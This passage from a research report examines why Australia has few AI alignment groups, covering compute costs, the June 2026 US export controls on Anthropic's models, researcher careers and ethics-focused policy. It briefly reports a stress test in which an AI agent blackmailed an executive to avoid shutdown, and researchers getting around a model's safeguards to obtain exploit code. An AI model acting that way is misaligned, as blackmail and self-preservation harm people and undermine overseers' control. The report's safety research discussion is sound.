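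If a V100 manages 30 trillion useful operations a second, about a quarter of its advertised maximum, each copy takes about four and a half hours and all 50 take about 220. Trial runs, mistakes and repeats usually use more time than the final experiment, so a realistic total is about five times that, or 1,100 chip-hours. To fit the model on one chip, she would leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, a common shortcut.

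Five hours on one of Gadi's V100s uses 180 service units, or 36 an hour, according to training slides by Chen (2024). At that rate, Sydney's quarterly limit covers about 8,300 hours, enough to keep nearly four V100s running all quarter. The table compares the student's study with two others. The cloud costs are based on an assumed price of $5 an hour for a similar chip.

| Study | V100-hours | Service units | Share of Sydney's quarterly limit | Commercial cloud |
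|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter model over 1 billion tokens | 150 | 5,300 | 2% | $740 |
| Fine-tuning study, 8 billion parameters | 1,100 | 40,000 | 13% | $5,600 |
| The same study, 70 billion parameters | 9,700 | 350,000 | 117% | $49,000 |

These are rough estimates, and the charging rate may have changed since 2024. But the student's study would fit within one quarter's limit even if it took seven times as long as estimated. On a commercial cloud it would cost about 4 per cent of what the ARC allows for one year of a postdoc.

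Her study is too small for the national competition. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre only accepts requests there for at least one million of its own units. The University of Sydney estimates that one Pawsey unit is worth about two of NCI's, so the minimum request would cover about 50 studies like hers.

Larger models require more memory as well as more time. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the four V100s in one of Gadi's nodes have 128 gigabytes in total. The student could split the model across nodes, which is slow and awkward, or use a few of Sydney's H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters. Just running one in compressed form would nearly fill eight H200s, a third of Sydney's cluster. Fine-tuning it would take more, and other research groups are waiting for the same chips.

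An Australian academic can do a lot of interpretability and fine-tuning work on small and medium-sized models without a computing grant. Repeating that work on the largest open-weight models is much harder.

### The American restriction of June 2026

Australians can use closed models only while the developer and its government allow it, so more chips would not secure access to them. In June 2026 the United States government withdrew its permission for two of these models.

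Anthropic, an American AI company, had released the two models, both versions of the same underlying system, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter signed by the secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter.

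Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

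On 26 June the department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

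In July, the Australian Academy of Science used the episode to argue for more domestic research. Its paper *To make AI work for Australia's interests* says that American export controls had cut Australia's scientists and firms off from the leading AI models by reserving them for US nationals. This is true, but the paper leaves out that Americans also lost access and that Fable 5 had been available again for about two weeks by then. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so hardly any Australian research project can have depended on it.

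The precedent may matter more than the 18 days. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export. The June letter, however, treats remote use of a model as something the department can license. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, but if the courts accept the department's position, the government could restrict remote use of any American model at short notice. It may not need a formal order, since OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners when the White House asked it to. An Australian student whose thesis depends on one closed model now has to allow for the chance of losing access to it halfway through.

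### Managed dependence or domestic capability

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for the US Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that Australia should accept that it depends on the United States and bargain over the terms. Only the United States and China develop frontier models, and Merchant rules out both relying on China, on security grounds, and building a frontier model in Australia. The most detailed proposal for government-owned "AI factories" would cost up to $5 billion over five years, while one estimate puts a serious attempt at the frontier at about US$500 billion. France and Canada have both backed national AI companies, and both companies are falling further behind. Australian-owned data centres would still need American chips, so Australia would be replacing one American supplier with another.

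Merchant wants Australia to seek access to the same models that Americans can use, and guaranteed computing inside Australia for sensitive work. She proposes three sets of agreements, with the US government, the AI companies and the American firms that build data centres in Australia. The first would exempt Australia from export controls on AI models, as the AUKUS defence pact already does for much of the defence trade. In return for these agreements, Australia would offer things the United States needs, such as processed gallium, sites for training new models and help with national security testing.

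The June order is a good test of this plan. It applied to all foreign persons, including those from allied countries. An agreement with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company had to comply with the order. Australia had already signed a memorandum with Anthropic, and Britain had signed with three companies. Only the exemption from the US government could have made a difference, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell Australians from everyone else, so it would presumably have shut them out even with an exemption.

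The Academy wants Australia to build more for itself. It asks for better supercomputers, a larger skilled workforce and more research spending, and says Australia could develop specialised models to fight bushfires, improve health and protect the Great Barrier Reef. *AI in Australia's interests* (Kim and Brown, 2026) takes a position between the two, proposing that Australia keep open-source models as a back-up while it negotiates for the best foreign ones. It also suggests that Britain, Canada and Australia could build an open model together.

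Merchant objects that a domestic model would be too weak to replace frontier models when access is cut off, and more expensive than importing when it isn't. This argument is strong for defence and industry but weaker for alignment research, where a model can be useful without being the best. A public model released with its training data and copies saved regularly during training would let researchers watch structure form inside a network, which closed developers don't allow. But some overseas developers already publish models like this, and a model for predicting bushfires would be little use for this research. An alignment group would benefit most from the Academy's proposal for more computing time for researchers in general, which is the part of its plan least specific to AI.

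Merchant proposes access terms for government and the commercial market, so her plan would help alignment researchers mainly as customers. Customers can prompt a model but don't get its parameters, which interpretability research requires.

### Whether access explains the shortage

If poor access to compute and frontier models were the main reason for the lack of groups, Australia should still have several in areas that need little access. The table compares each area's access needs with the people counted earlier.

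| Type of research | What an Australian academic can get | Named academics in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Everything it needs | Hutter |
| Reinforcement learning in small simulations | Everything it needs | Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley |
| Interpretability and the study of training | Open-weight models; enough chips for small and medium sizes | Wei |
| Fine-tuning experiments | The same, with less room for large models | None confirmed |
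| Behavioural testing of the newest models | Access as paying customers, with the risk of interruption | None confirmed |

The named people work mostly in areas where equipment matters least, as the access explanation predicts. But five people are too few to read much into the pattern, and even the theorists have no dedicated group, though one would need only some students and very little equipment. Limited computing may help explain which kinds of alignment research Australians do, but it doesn't explain why so few of them do the kinds that need little of it.

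A shortage of GPUs also doesn't easily explain why alignment in particular has so few groups. Australia has many researchers in computer vision and other parts of machine learning, and they need many of the same chips. Machine learning was among the subjects of this year's applications to NCI. A general shortage would hold back all of these fields, and it would probably affect alignment research on small models less than most.

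The delay in getting good open-weight models is also too short to matter much. Edwards and Emberson found in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Janet Egan, an Australian researcher at a Washington think tank, says in the podcast interview *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (Walker, 2026) that AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves for another two or three months. A student in Melbourne who works on open-weight models would then be six or seven months behind the staff of an AI company. A doctorate takes years, so even a student who began with the newest model would finish with one that was badly out of date.

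Open-weight models may become harder to get. Egan describes discussions in China, where many of the best ones come from, about no longer publishing the most advanced. One reason is that anyone who has a model's parameters can easily train away its safeguards. If the releases stopped, interpretability researchers would suffer more than anyone else in the field, and Australians would have no domestic substitute. But this and another American export order are future risks, so they can't explain why Australia had few alignment groups in 2024.

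A better argument for the importance of access is that credible safety testing requires the newest models. Some dangerous abilities may appear only in the most capable systems. A safeguard that works on a small model may fail on one capable enough to get around it, and outsiders cannot download a closed model or the filters built into the product. Researchers who studied only open-weight models could spend years on problems that the leading companies no longer have and miss the problems those companies currently face.

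This argument is convincing for tests of particular products, but less so for research on how models work. The Amazon case illustrates both points. Only someone with access to Fable 5 could find the gap in its safeguards, but Anthropic reproduced the behaviour behind the gap on much weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, part of a Chinese series of open-weight models. An academic could have studied that behaviour, though not Fable's filters, on chips in Australia.

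Access before release is harder to get than access as a customer, and more valuable, because the developer can still fix what testers find. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, but it does not name a university. An Australian professor wanting to do this work would probably have to go through the Australian AISI or move overseas. Professors in most other countries would also have to join or persuade one of a handful of institutions, so a lack of early access does little to explain why Australia in particular has so few groups.

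## Career histories: where trained researchers went

Around 2018 the Australian National University (ANU) had something close to a dedicated alignment group. Marcus Hutter was a professor there, several of his students were writing about the safety of very capable agents, and he had won funding from both the ARC and a foreign charity. The work needed hardly any computing power and no access to anyone's models. The group still dispersed, and most of the members whose later careers are easy to trace ended up at AI companies.

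### Hutter's group at ANU

The group's main subject was AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter devised. AIXI isn't told what sort of world it is in, so it gives every world that a computer program could simulate a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. A world that takes a 20-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30 bits. As AIXI acts and observes, it reweights the worlds by how well they predicted what happened, and it always picks the action with the highest expected total reward across them. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every world.

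AIXI is useful for studying safety because nobody can blame its mistakes on poor engineering. If a perfect reward-maximiser does something terrible, the fault must lie in the reward or in our definition of "perfect".

Tom Everitt, who came to ANU from Sweden, wrote his doctoral thesis on this kind of problem, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* lists the papers he co-wrote as a student. One is on wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task. Another is on agents that can rewrite their own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, who were all at ANU, surveys the known safety problems of artificial general intelligence and the research on solving them.

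A later thesis, Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a more surprising result from joint work with Michael Cohen and Hutter. They proved that every "asymptotically optimal" agent eventually becomes incapacitated. Asymptotically optimal means roughly that, in any world, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. An agent can only guarantee this by continuing to explore in case it has missed something better, and sooner or later it will try an action that destroys it.

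They also designed an alternative, Mentee, which explores only by copying a human mentor who knows what is safe. It asks for help less and less often and eventually outperforms the mentor. Catt ran the experiments on a 10×10 grid with traps, where Mentee beat the asymptotically optimal agents because those agents often fell into the traps. The theorem does not depend on this toy world.

The ARC helped fund this research. Catt credits grant DP150104590, whose number identifies it as a Discovery Project from the 2015 round. Hutter's *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* credits the same grant for a 2024 textbook on AIXI and lists the book's field of research codes. Coding and information theory has the largest share, at 30 per cent, and none of the codes refers to safety. Anyone searching the ARC's records for alignment could easily miss the grant.

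Hutter also received US$276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risk. The institute's web page *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023) describes a project to extend the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of the world they act in, explore safely and have goals aligned with human values. The award is older than the page and probably dates from 2018. At today's prices, it would pay for the small group costed earlier, without its leader, for about a year.

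The group had a continuing leader, students, and money from more than one source. Alignment may not have been its main subject, since much of its work was about intelligence in general. It still came closer to meeting the full definition of a dedicated group than anything at ANU today.

Jan Leike is its best-known graduate. He took his first degree in Freiburg, Germany, and finished his ANU doctorate under Hutter in 2016. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, he then spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind. Leike writes in *About me* that he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a method in which people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. He moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and to Anthropic in 2024, where he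 co-leads the Alignment Science team.

Everitt became a research scientist at DeepMind. So did John Aslanides, who grew up in Canberra and wrote a master's thesis on reinforcement learning under Leike and Hutter. Aslanides says in *About* that he has worked at DeepMind in London since 2017, though he calls himself an AI researcher and doesn't mention alignment. Catt has since published with Hutter and several DeepMind researchers, so he probably works at DeepMind too.

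DeepMind was an obvious destination. Before he came to ANU, Hutter had hired Shane Legg as a doctoral student to study AIXI, as he recalls in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*, and Legg later co-founded the company. Joel Veness, one of Catt's supervisors, worked there. In an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike said that DeepMind's technical safety team most needed people with machine learning doctorates or equivalent experience. A student finishing at ANU that year therefore had an employer in London that was recruiting and had staff who already knew the work.

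Hutter also left. In the 2018 news on his website, he announced doctoral scholarships and a postdoc position, marked "postponed", and in the 2019 news he reported that he had moved to DeepMind. He gives no reason for the postponement. Perhaps he didn't get the money and gave up on building the group, or perhaps he already expected to leave and did not want to recruit students he couldn't supervise. He continued supervising his existing students until they finished. Catt, who had started in July 2018, submitted his thesis in April 2022, almost three years after Hutter's move.

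### Murfet and Timaeus

Daniel Murfet came to alignment from pure mathematics through singular learning theory, which draws on algebraic geometry. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel Murfet*, lists his interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories, but not AI.

One of the theory's predictions is that learning can proceed in jumps. Imagine a learner that considers every setting of a network's parameters and weights each by how well it fits the data. With n training examples, it favours the region of settings where

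nL + λ log n

is smallest. L is the average error of the best setting in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. With little data, a crude but simple solution wins. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so a more accurate and more complex solution takes over. If the complex solution has an error lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. Real networks learn by making small adjustments to one setting at a time, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, though something similar may happen during training.

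Murfet now works for the non-profit Timaeus. Its founding post, *Announcing Timaeus*, credits him with establishing its research agenda while he was a mathematician at Melbourne. The founders who ran it were Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from Amsterdam, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London. Another version of the post names Murfet as research director and still places him at Melbourne, so for a while he could do both jobs.

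Timaeus also hoped to pilot a course at Melbourne in late 2024 called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", modelled on the methods courses that physics students take. A few months later, Daniel Murfet, the person best placed to teach it, had left the university. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he writes only that he left "to direct research at Timaeus on AI safety", and he doesn't complain about Melbourne or mention leaving Australia. He was in Sydney at the end of that year to help run the mathematics programme.

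At least one of Murfet's former students, Liam Carroll, stayed in Australia. He finished a master's thesis under Murfet in 2021, on the jumps that the formula above predicts. He now does technical alignment research, but no university employs him to do it. After his thesis he worked independently on a private grant, and he is now at the Gradient Institute, which shares the cost of his post with Timaeus.

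Matthew Farrugia-Roberts took two degrees at the University of Melbourne. According to the University of Oxford's *Matthew Farrugia Roberts*, he was an intern at an AI safety centre in Berkeley, a research assistant in Cambridge and a research associate at Timaeus before starting a doctorate at Oxford in 2024. During those years he also worked at Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. One person's CV is weak evidence, but it is interesting that the university's opening for him was in AI ethics.

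### Who left Australia

| Person | Origin | At an Australian university | Next post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | Germany | Professor, ANU | DeepMind, 2019 | DeepMind; honorary professor at ANU |
| Leike | Studied in Germany | Doctorate, ANU, 2016 | Fellowship at Oxford | Anthropic |
| Everitt | Sweden | Doctorate, ANU, 2019 | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Aslanides | Australia | Master's, ANU, 2016 | DeepMind, 2017 | DeepMind |
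| Catt | Not confirmed | Doctorate, ANU, 2022 | Probably DeepMind | Not confirmed |
| Murfet | Not confirmed | Mathematician, Melbourne | Timaeus, 2025 | Timaeus |
| Carroll | Not confirmed | Master's, Melbourne, 2021 | Independent research | Gradient Institute |
| Farrugia-Roberts | Not confirmed | Bachelor's and master's, Melbourne | Research jobs in Australia and abroad | Doctoral student, Oxford |

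Of these eight people, only Aslanides is confirmed to be a case of brain drain in the usual sense, an Australian who trained at home and then emigrated. Farrugia-Roberts and Catt may also be cases.

Hutter, Leike and Everitt were foreigners who came to Australia and later left. The Conversation's *Marcus Hutter* describes him as born and raised in Munich, and he had worked in Switzerland before ANU. For at least a decade, Canberra attracted European talent in a subject that hardly anyone else taught. Australia lost these three as it lost Aslanides, but a scheme to bring Australians home would not reach them. Murfet and Carroll left universities, though Carroll, at least, stayed in the country.

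Two other Australians run alignment organisations in California. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the mentoring programme MATS, has a doctorate in physics from the University of Queensland. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, appears to have studied at ANU. Neither was an alignment academic when he left Australia, so no Australian alignment group lost a member. Australian universities do produce people who could do this work, but these two took it up seriously elsewhere.

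Enough people trained or taught in Australia and then moved into alignment research elsewhere to have staffed a group in Canberra and perhaps a small one in Melbourne. In both cities, the work at the university also shrank after the person leading it left. We would expect this pattern if departures explain the shortage, but we might also see it if universities had no jobs for these people.

### Pay and job security

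The ARC's postdoc rate comes to about $97,600 a year in salary, excluding the 30 per cent for superannuation and other costs. A lecturer at an Australian university usually starts above $110,000. In 2025 Anthropic was advertising alignment research posts in San Francisco at more than US$300,000 (roughly A$450,000), before any shares. The UK AI Security Institute was offering researchers about £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly A$130,000 to A$290,000).

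No plausible adjustment for San Francisco's high rents closes a gap of that size. The jobs also aren't strictly comparable, because a company that pays four times a postdoc's salary can be choosy about whom it hires. An Australian university could match the lower half of the British range for a senior academic, but its pay would still be far below the American company's.

Job security in universities depends on the position. A postdoc's contract normally ends with the grant that funds it, and the university has no obligation to offer another. A continuing lecturer has one of the safer jobs in the economy but must do a good deal of teaching. AI companies offer permanent jobs but reorganise often. In the month Leike resigned from OpenAI, the company disbanded the team he had co-led, less than a year after announcing it. He had a new job at Anthropic within weeks. An experienced alignment researcher's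 security currently depends on how many employers want to hire them, and few of the employers seeking technical specialists are in Australia.

Pay alone can't explain these careers. Leike first moved to a six-month fellowship, which was less secure than an ordinary Australian postdoc. Farrugia-Roberts went to Oxford as a student. Murfet gave up a university career for a small non-profit, and non-profits rarely match what the big laboratories pay. All three got the chance to spend their working hours on alignment among others doing the same. It would cost an Australian university much less to offer that than to offer a Californian salary.

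### Cause or effect

Students usually leave the university that trains them. A professor who supervises ten doctorates over a career vacates only one chair on retiring, so most of the ten have to go elsewhere even when the field is healthy. If, for illustration, each graduate had a one in five chance of getting a lasting academic job in Australia, there would be a 41 per cent chance that none of four graduates got one. The departures of Leike, Everitt, Aslanides and Catt would be unremarkable in any small field.

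It matters more that neither Hutter nor Murfet seems to have had a successor in alignment. Australian universities have lost other prominent people in AI. Robert Williamson, who had spent most of his career in Canberra, took a chair in Germany in 2021, as Cyber Valley's *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen* reports. In September 2026 Simon Lucey stepped down as head of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning to lead a new AI venture. Adelaide University's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026) announces both his departure and an international search for a new director. Adelaide has decided that it wants a machine learning institute, so the director's position remains after Lucey leaves.

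Neither ANU nor Melbourne had a position dedicated to alignment. Hutter was a professor of computer science who chose to work on universal agents, and some of his students chose to work on safety. Murfet's department knew him as an algebraic geometer, and if Melbourne replaced him, it could reasonably have hired another algebraic geometer. The departures ended alignment research at these universities because it had depended on the interests of particular people. I think this is the best reason to treat emigration as partly an effect of the lack of alignment posts.

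Recruitment by overseas employers may be a cause of the shortage, because they can attract even people with secure jobs. Hutter was a professor and left. The same thing happens in other countries. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Tsimerman is leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, days after winning the Fields Medal. If an employer can recruit him at that moment, a new lecturer in Canberra might leave once they became well known. But because companies also recruit from universities elsewhere, this could explain an Australian shortage only if it affected Australia more than other places, or if Australian universities were worse at replacing the people they lose.

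The sample makes all of this harder to judge because it favours people who are easy to trace. Leike is easy to trace because he is famous, partly for what he did after leaving. Someone who wrote a safety thesis at ANU and then took a job at a bank in Sydney probably has no biography online. Hutter's papers from these years have other co-authors, including Sultan Javed Majeed and Jarryd Martin, according to ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*. A full list of his students might look quite different from the table. If he had 20, the share who left Australia could be anywhere from a fifth, counting only the four traceable departures, to 100 per cent. Nobody can calculate the real figure because no public register records where alignment researchers trained and where they went.

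ANU and Melbourne could provide part of the answer from their own records by listing every doctoral and master's thesis on alignment since about 2010 and finding out where each graduate was working five years later. They would need to compare these graduates with another group, such as computer vision graduates from the same departments. If both groups left Australia at the same rate, emigration would not explain why computer vision has many Australian research groups and alignment has almost none.

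Asking the people who left what other jobs they had been offered would also help. Turning down an Australian lectureship in alignment is evidence that overseas employers are attracting people away, while looking for such a job and finding none is evidence that the lack of posts preceded the departures. The most direct test would be for a university to advertise a continuing position in technical alignment, with funding for two or three students, and publish the number of qualified applicants. If good people applied from London and San Francisco, the shortage of posts would look like the main problem. If nobody suitable applied, or the person appointed left for a laboratory two years later, it would be much harder to blame the universities for not creating the job sooner.

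## Documents: how AI ethics came to frame the subject

Universities are more likely to create posts in subjects that governments treat as important. From 2019 until recently, Australian ministers and officials mostly treated the dangers of AI as a matter of ethics. They worried about biased decisions, loss of privacy and systems whose results nobody could challenge, but seldom about systems that might escape human control. Their documents are good evidence of these priorities. It is much harder to tell whether the priorities deprived alignment researchers of funding, because policy papers don't list the projects that the government would otherwise have funded.

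### The ethics principles of 2019

The federal government paid for a discussion paper on AI ethics from Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger et al., 2019), based its argument on things that had already gone wrong. In 2016 the government had published supposedly anonymous health records, and researchers found they could identify people in them. A Houston school district had used secret commercial software to assess teachers and sometimes to fire them. US judges were using a program called COMPAS to predict who would reoffend, and an investigation suggested that its mistakes made black Americans look more dangerous than they were.

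Dawson and colleagues covered only "narrow AI", which performs a specific function. They left out general AI, comparable to human intelligence across many fields, because they did not think it likely by 2030. This excluded most alignment research, which mainly concerns systems more general and capable than those of 2019. The forecast looks poor now that one model can write software, draft a contract and tutor a student, but many computer scientists would have agreed with it at the time.

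The government published the final version in November 2019 as *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2019). Both versions have eight principles, but the final list includes one on reliability and safety that the draft lacked, under which AI systems should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose". OpenAI's boat, which kept circling a lagoon, would have failed that test. Under another principle, systems should be "aligned with human values" and should not deceive people or hide what they are really doing.

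An academic could have cited either sentence to justify an alignment project. But the advice that follows is about testing, monitoring and deciding who is responsible, which an organisation does with a product it has bought. The principles don't cover a system that pursues its own goal or resists correction.

Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles shaped later research and policy. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) reports interviews with CSIRO scientists and engineers about how their work related to each principle. In 2024 Australian governments adopted the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, which explains how to apply the same principles to AI in the public service.

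The large university programmes on AI and society had similar subjects. The ARC's ADM+S centre studies automated decisions. ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project came closer to alignment because it studied how to build values into AI, but neither programme focused mainly on loss of control.

### The 2023 consultation and the open letter

In June 2023 the government began a public consultation on "safe and responsible AI". Earlier that week, hundreds of AI experts had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Koch read the statement to Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, and asked him to explain the risk. Husic talked about automated decisions and gave Robodebt as his example.

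Robodebt was a government scheme that sent welfare recipients unlawful debt notices. It averaged a person's yearly income across every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and could be billed for benefits they had been entitled to. Husic's answer was a serious one, since a royal commission was still investigating the scheme when he spoke, but it wasn't about extinction.

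Husic's other examples that month were also current harms. He told Grattan, in *Politics with Michelle Grattan*, that he was worried about misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). A news report archived by News Sniffer lists deepfakes, algorithmic bias and interference in democratic processes among the dangers behind the consultation. *Submission* (Floreani, 2023), the response from the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, called for human rights to be at the centre of the government's approach. Hill, a member of Husic's party, had a different emphasis, telling Parliament in February that government action on general AI was urgent (*Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, 2023).

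In July a new group, Australians for AI Safety, published an open letter to Husic. Good Ancestors Policy, a lobby group, organised it with help from people in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the signatories asked the minister to do four things:

- recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI
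- address them alongside the risks already known
- work with other countries on international governance
- support research into AI safety

Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* shows that they wanted this research support to go to universities. Richard Dazeley of Deakin, one of the signatories, wanted AI companies to be more open and said it was neither safe nor ethical to release more advanced systems before researchers had the tools to analyse them.

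Greg Sadler, the group's spokesman, said that Husic had dismissed catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". Sadler did not say in his release when Husic used those words, and they are not in the June television interview. Another supporter complained that the government had filled 42 pages of its discussion paper without mentioning the main thing people were talking about. The signatories wanted safety research in addition to the work Husic was already backing, and were not asking him to care less about bias or privacy.

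One supporter of the letter thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in international negotiations if nothing changed. But in November 2023, Husic and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, attended an AI safety summit in Britain, where Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The declaration covers the danger that people could lose control of highly capable systems that don't follow human intent. Even so, Australia did not announce a safety institute for another two years.

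### The National AI Plan and after

Meanwhile, the government worked on mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI. It appointed 12 temporary advisers. The Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group* describes them as coming from law and technology. Harms to individuals were still prominent. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, treats bias, discrimination and lack of transparency as significant risks, especially in automated decisions.

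The government then dropped the mandatory rules. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and regulators instead. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) points out that the safety section is only one of the plan's actions. But the plan makes a new distinction, which ABC News reported when the head of the Australian AISI was appointed. "Upstream" risks come from AI models' capabilities and from how developers build and train them, while "downstream" harms are the effects on people once the systems are in use. The institute has to work on both. Misalignment can arise in training, so it can count as an upstream risk.

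It doesn't fit as easily into the rest of the plan, under which each regulator deals with AI harms in its own area. Australians for AI Safety (2026) relied on that rule when asking biosecurity officials to require safety screening of imported synthetic DNA. The request made sense because Australia has a biosecurity regulator. No regulator is responsible for misaligned AI, and the Australian AISI has no regulatory powers.

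The largest change in wording came in Charlton's July 2026 speech. He listed frontier risks that included autonomous systems and biological weapons, "and above all, misalignment". One of his examples was a stress test in which an AI agent, managing email for a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The agent resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton said that this was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world.

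| Year | Document | Harms in it | Loss of control or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Data61 discussion paper | Privacy breaches, biased predictions, unexplained decisions | Set aside, with general AI unlikely by 2030 |
| 2019 | AI ethics principles | Discrimination, lost privacy, manipulation | No scenario, but systems should match their purpose and human values |
| 2023 | "Safe and responsible AI" consultation | Deepfakes, algorithmic bias, interference in democracy | Missing, according to supporters of the letter |
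| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse and other risks, especially from the most advanced models | Yes |
| 2025 | National AI Plan | "Downstream" effects of systems in use | Room for it among "upstream" risks |
| 2026 | Charlton's speech | Risks to children, surveillance of workers, unfair decisions | Yes, as the chief frontier risk |

In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed AI safety mandates. *Monash experts* (2026), published by The AIMN, reported academics' comments on whether the mandates would go far enough to prevent harmful incidents.

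### Did ethics displace alignment?

The displacement claim is that AI ethics absorbed money, academic posts and attention that alignment would otherwise have received. The published complaints are only about attention. Sadler objected that a minister was ignoring catastrophic risk. In *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, a member of the public asked for a safety institute that would work only on alignment, and warned senators not to confuse existential risks with other risks. Neither writer alleged that an ethicist had taken a grant or a lectureship from an alignment researcher.

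For ordinary grants, the claim looks weak. Humanities and social science panels assess Discovery Projects applications from philosophers and lawyers, while the engineering and computing panel assesses those from computer scientists. The two groups may still compete, because success rates in computing are close to the overall average, which suggests that a panel with more applications gets more money. But the effect would be tiny. Suppose 100 of the 2,590 applications in the 2024 round had been about AI ethics, which is surely too many. Without them, if the ARC had still made 421 awards, the success rate would have risen from 16.3 to 16.9 per cent. Five alignment proposals would then have won about 0.03 more grants in total.

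Centres of Excellence are different because bids on every subject compete for the same pool of money. If ADM+S had lost, its grant would have gone to another bid, which could have been on almost any subject. The grant could have gone to alignment only if somebody had proposed an alignment centre, and there is no public sign that anybody did.

It is most plausible that AI ethics displaced alignment in universities' own spending, since a few senior people decide how that money is used. ANU's spending on Humanising Machine Intelligence and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's job at Melbourne's AI ethics centre both fit this claim, but neither shows that an administrator had to choose between ethics and alignment. A planning paper in which a committee turned down an alignment post in favour of an ethics post would be much stronger evidence. The order of events also matters, because Marcus Hutter's group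 at ANU formed before the ethics principles existed and had begun losing members to DeepMind by 2017.

The claim is strongest for attention, because a minister can give only so many speeches and assign only so many officials. For several years the people responsible for AI policy mostly described its dangers in terms of ethics. A university that read these documents to learn what the government wanted would have found many reasons to hire a specialist in algorithmic fairness and few to hire one in scalable oversight. Public opinion can't fully explain that emphasis. The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reports that 1,141 people surveyed in early 2024 ranked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" as the top priority for government action. The ranking depends on the options people were given, but it suggests that voters would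 have understood a minister who talked about catastrophic risk.

### What the ethicists can say in reply

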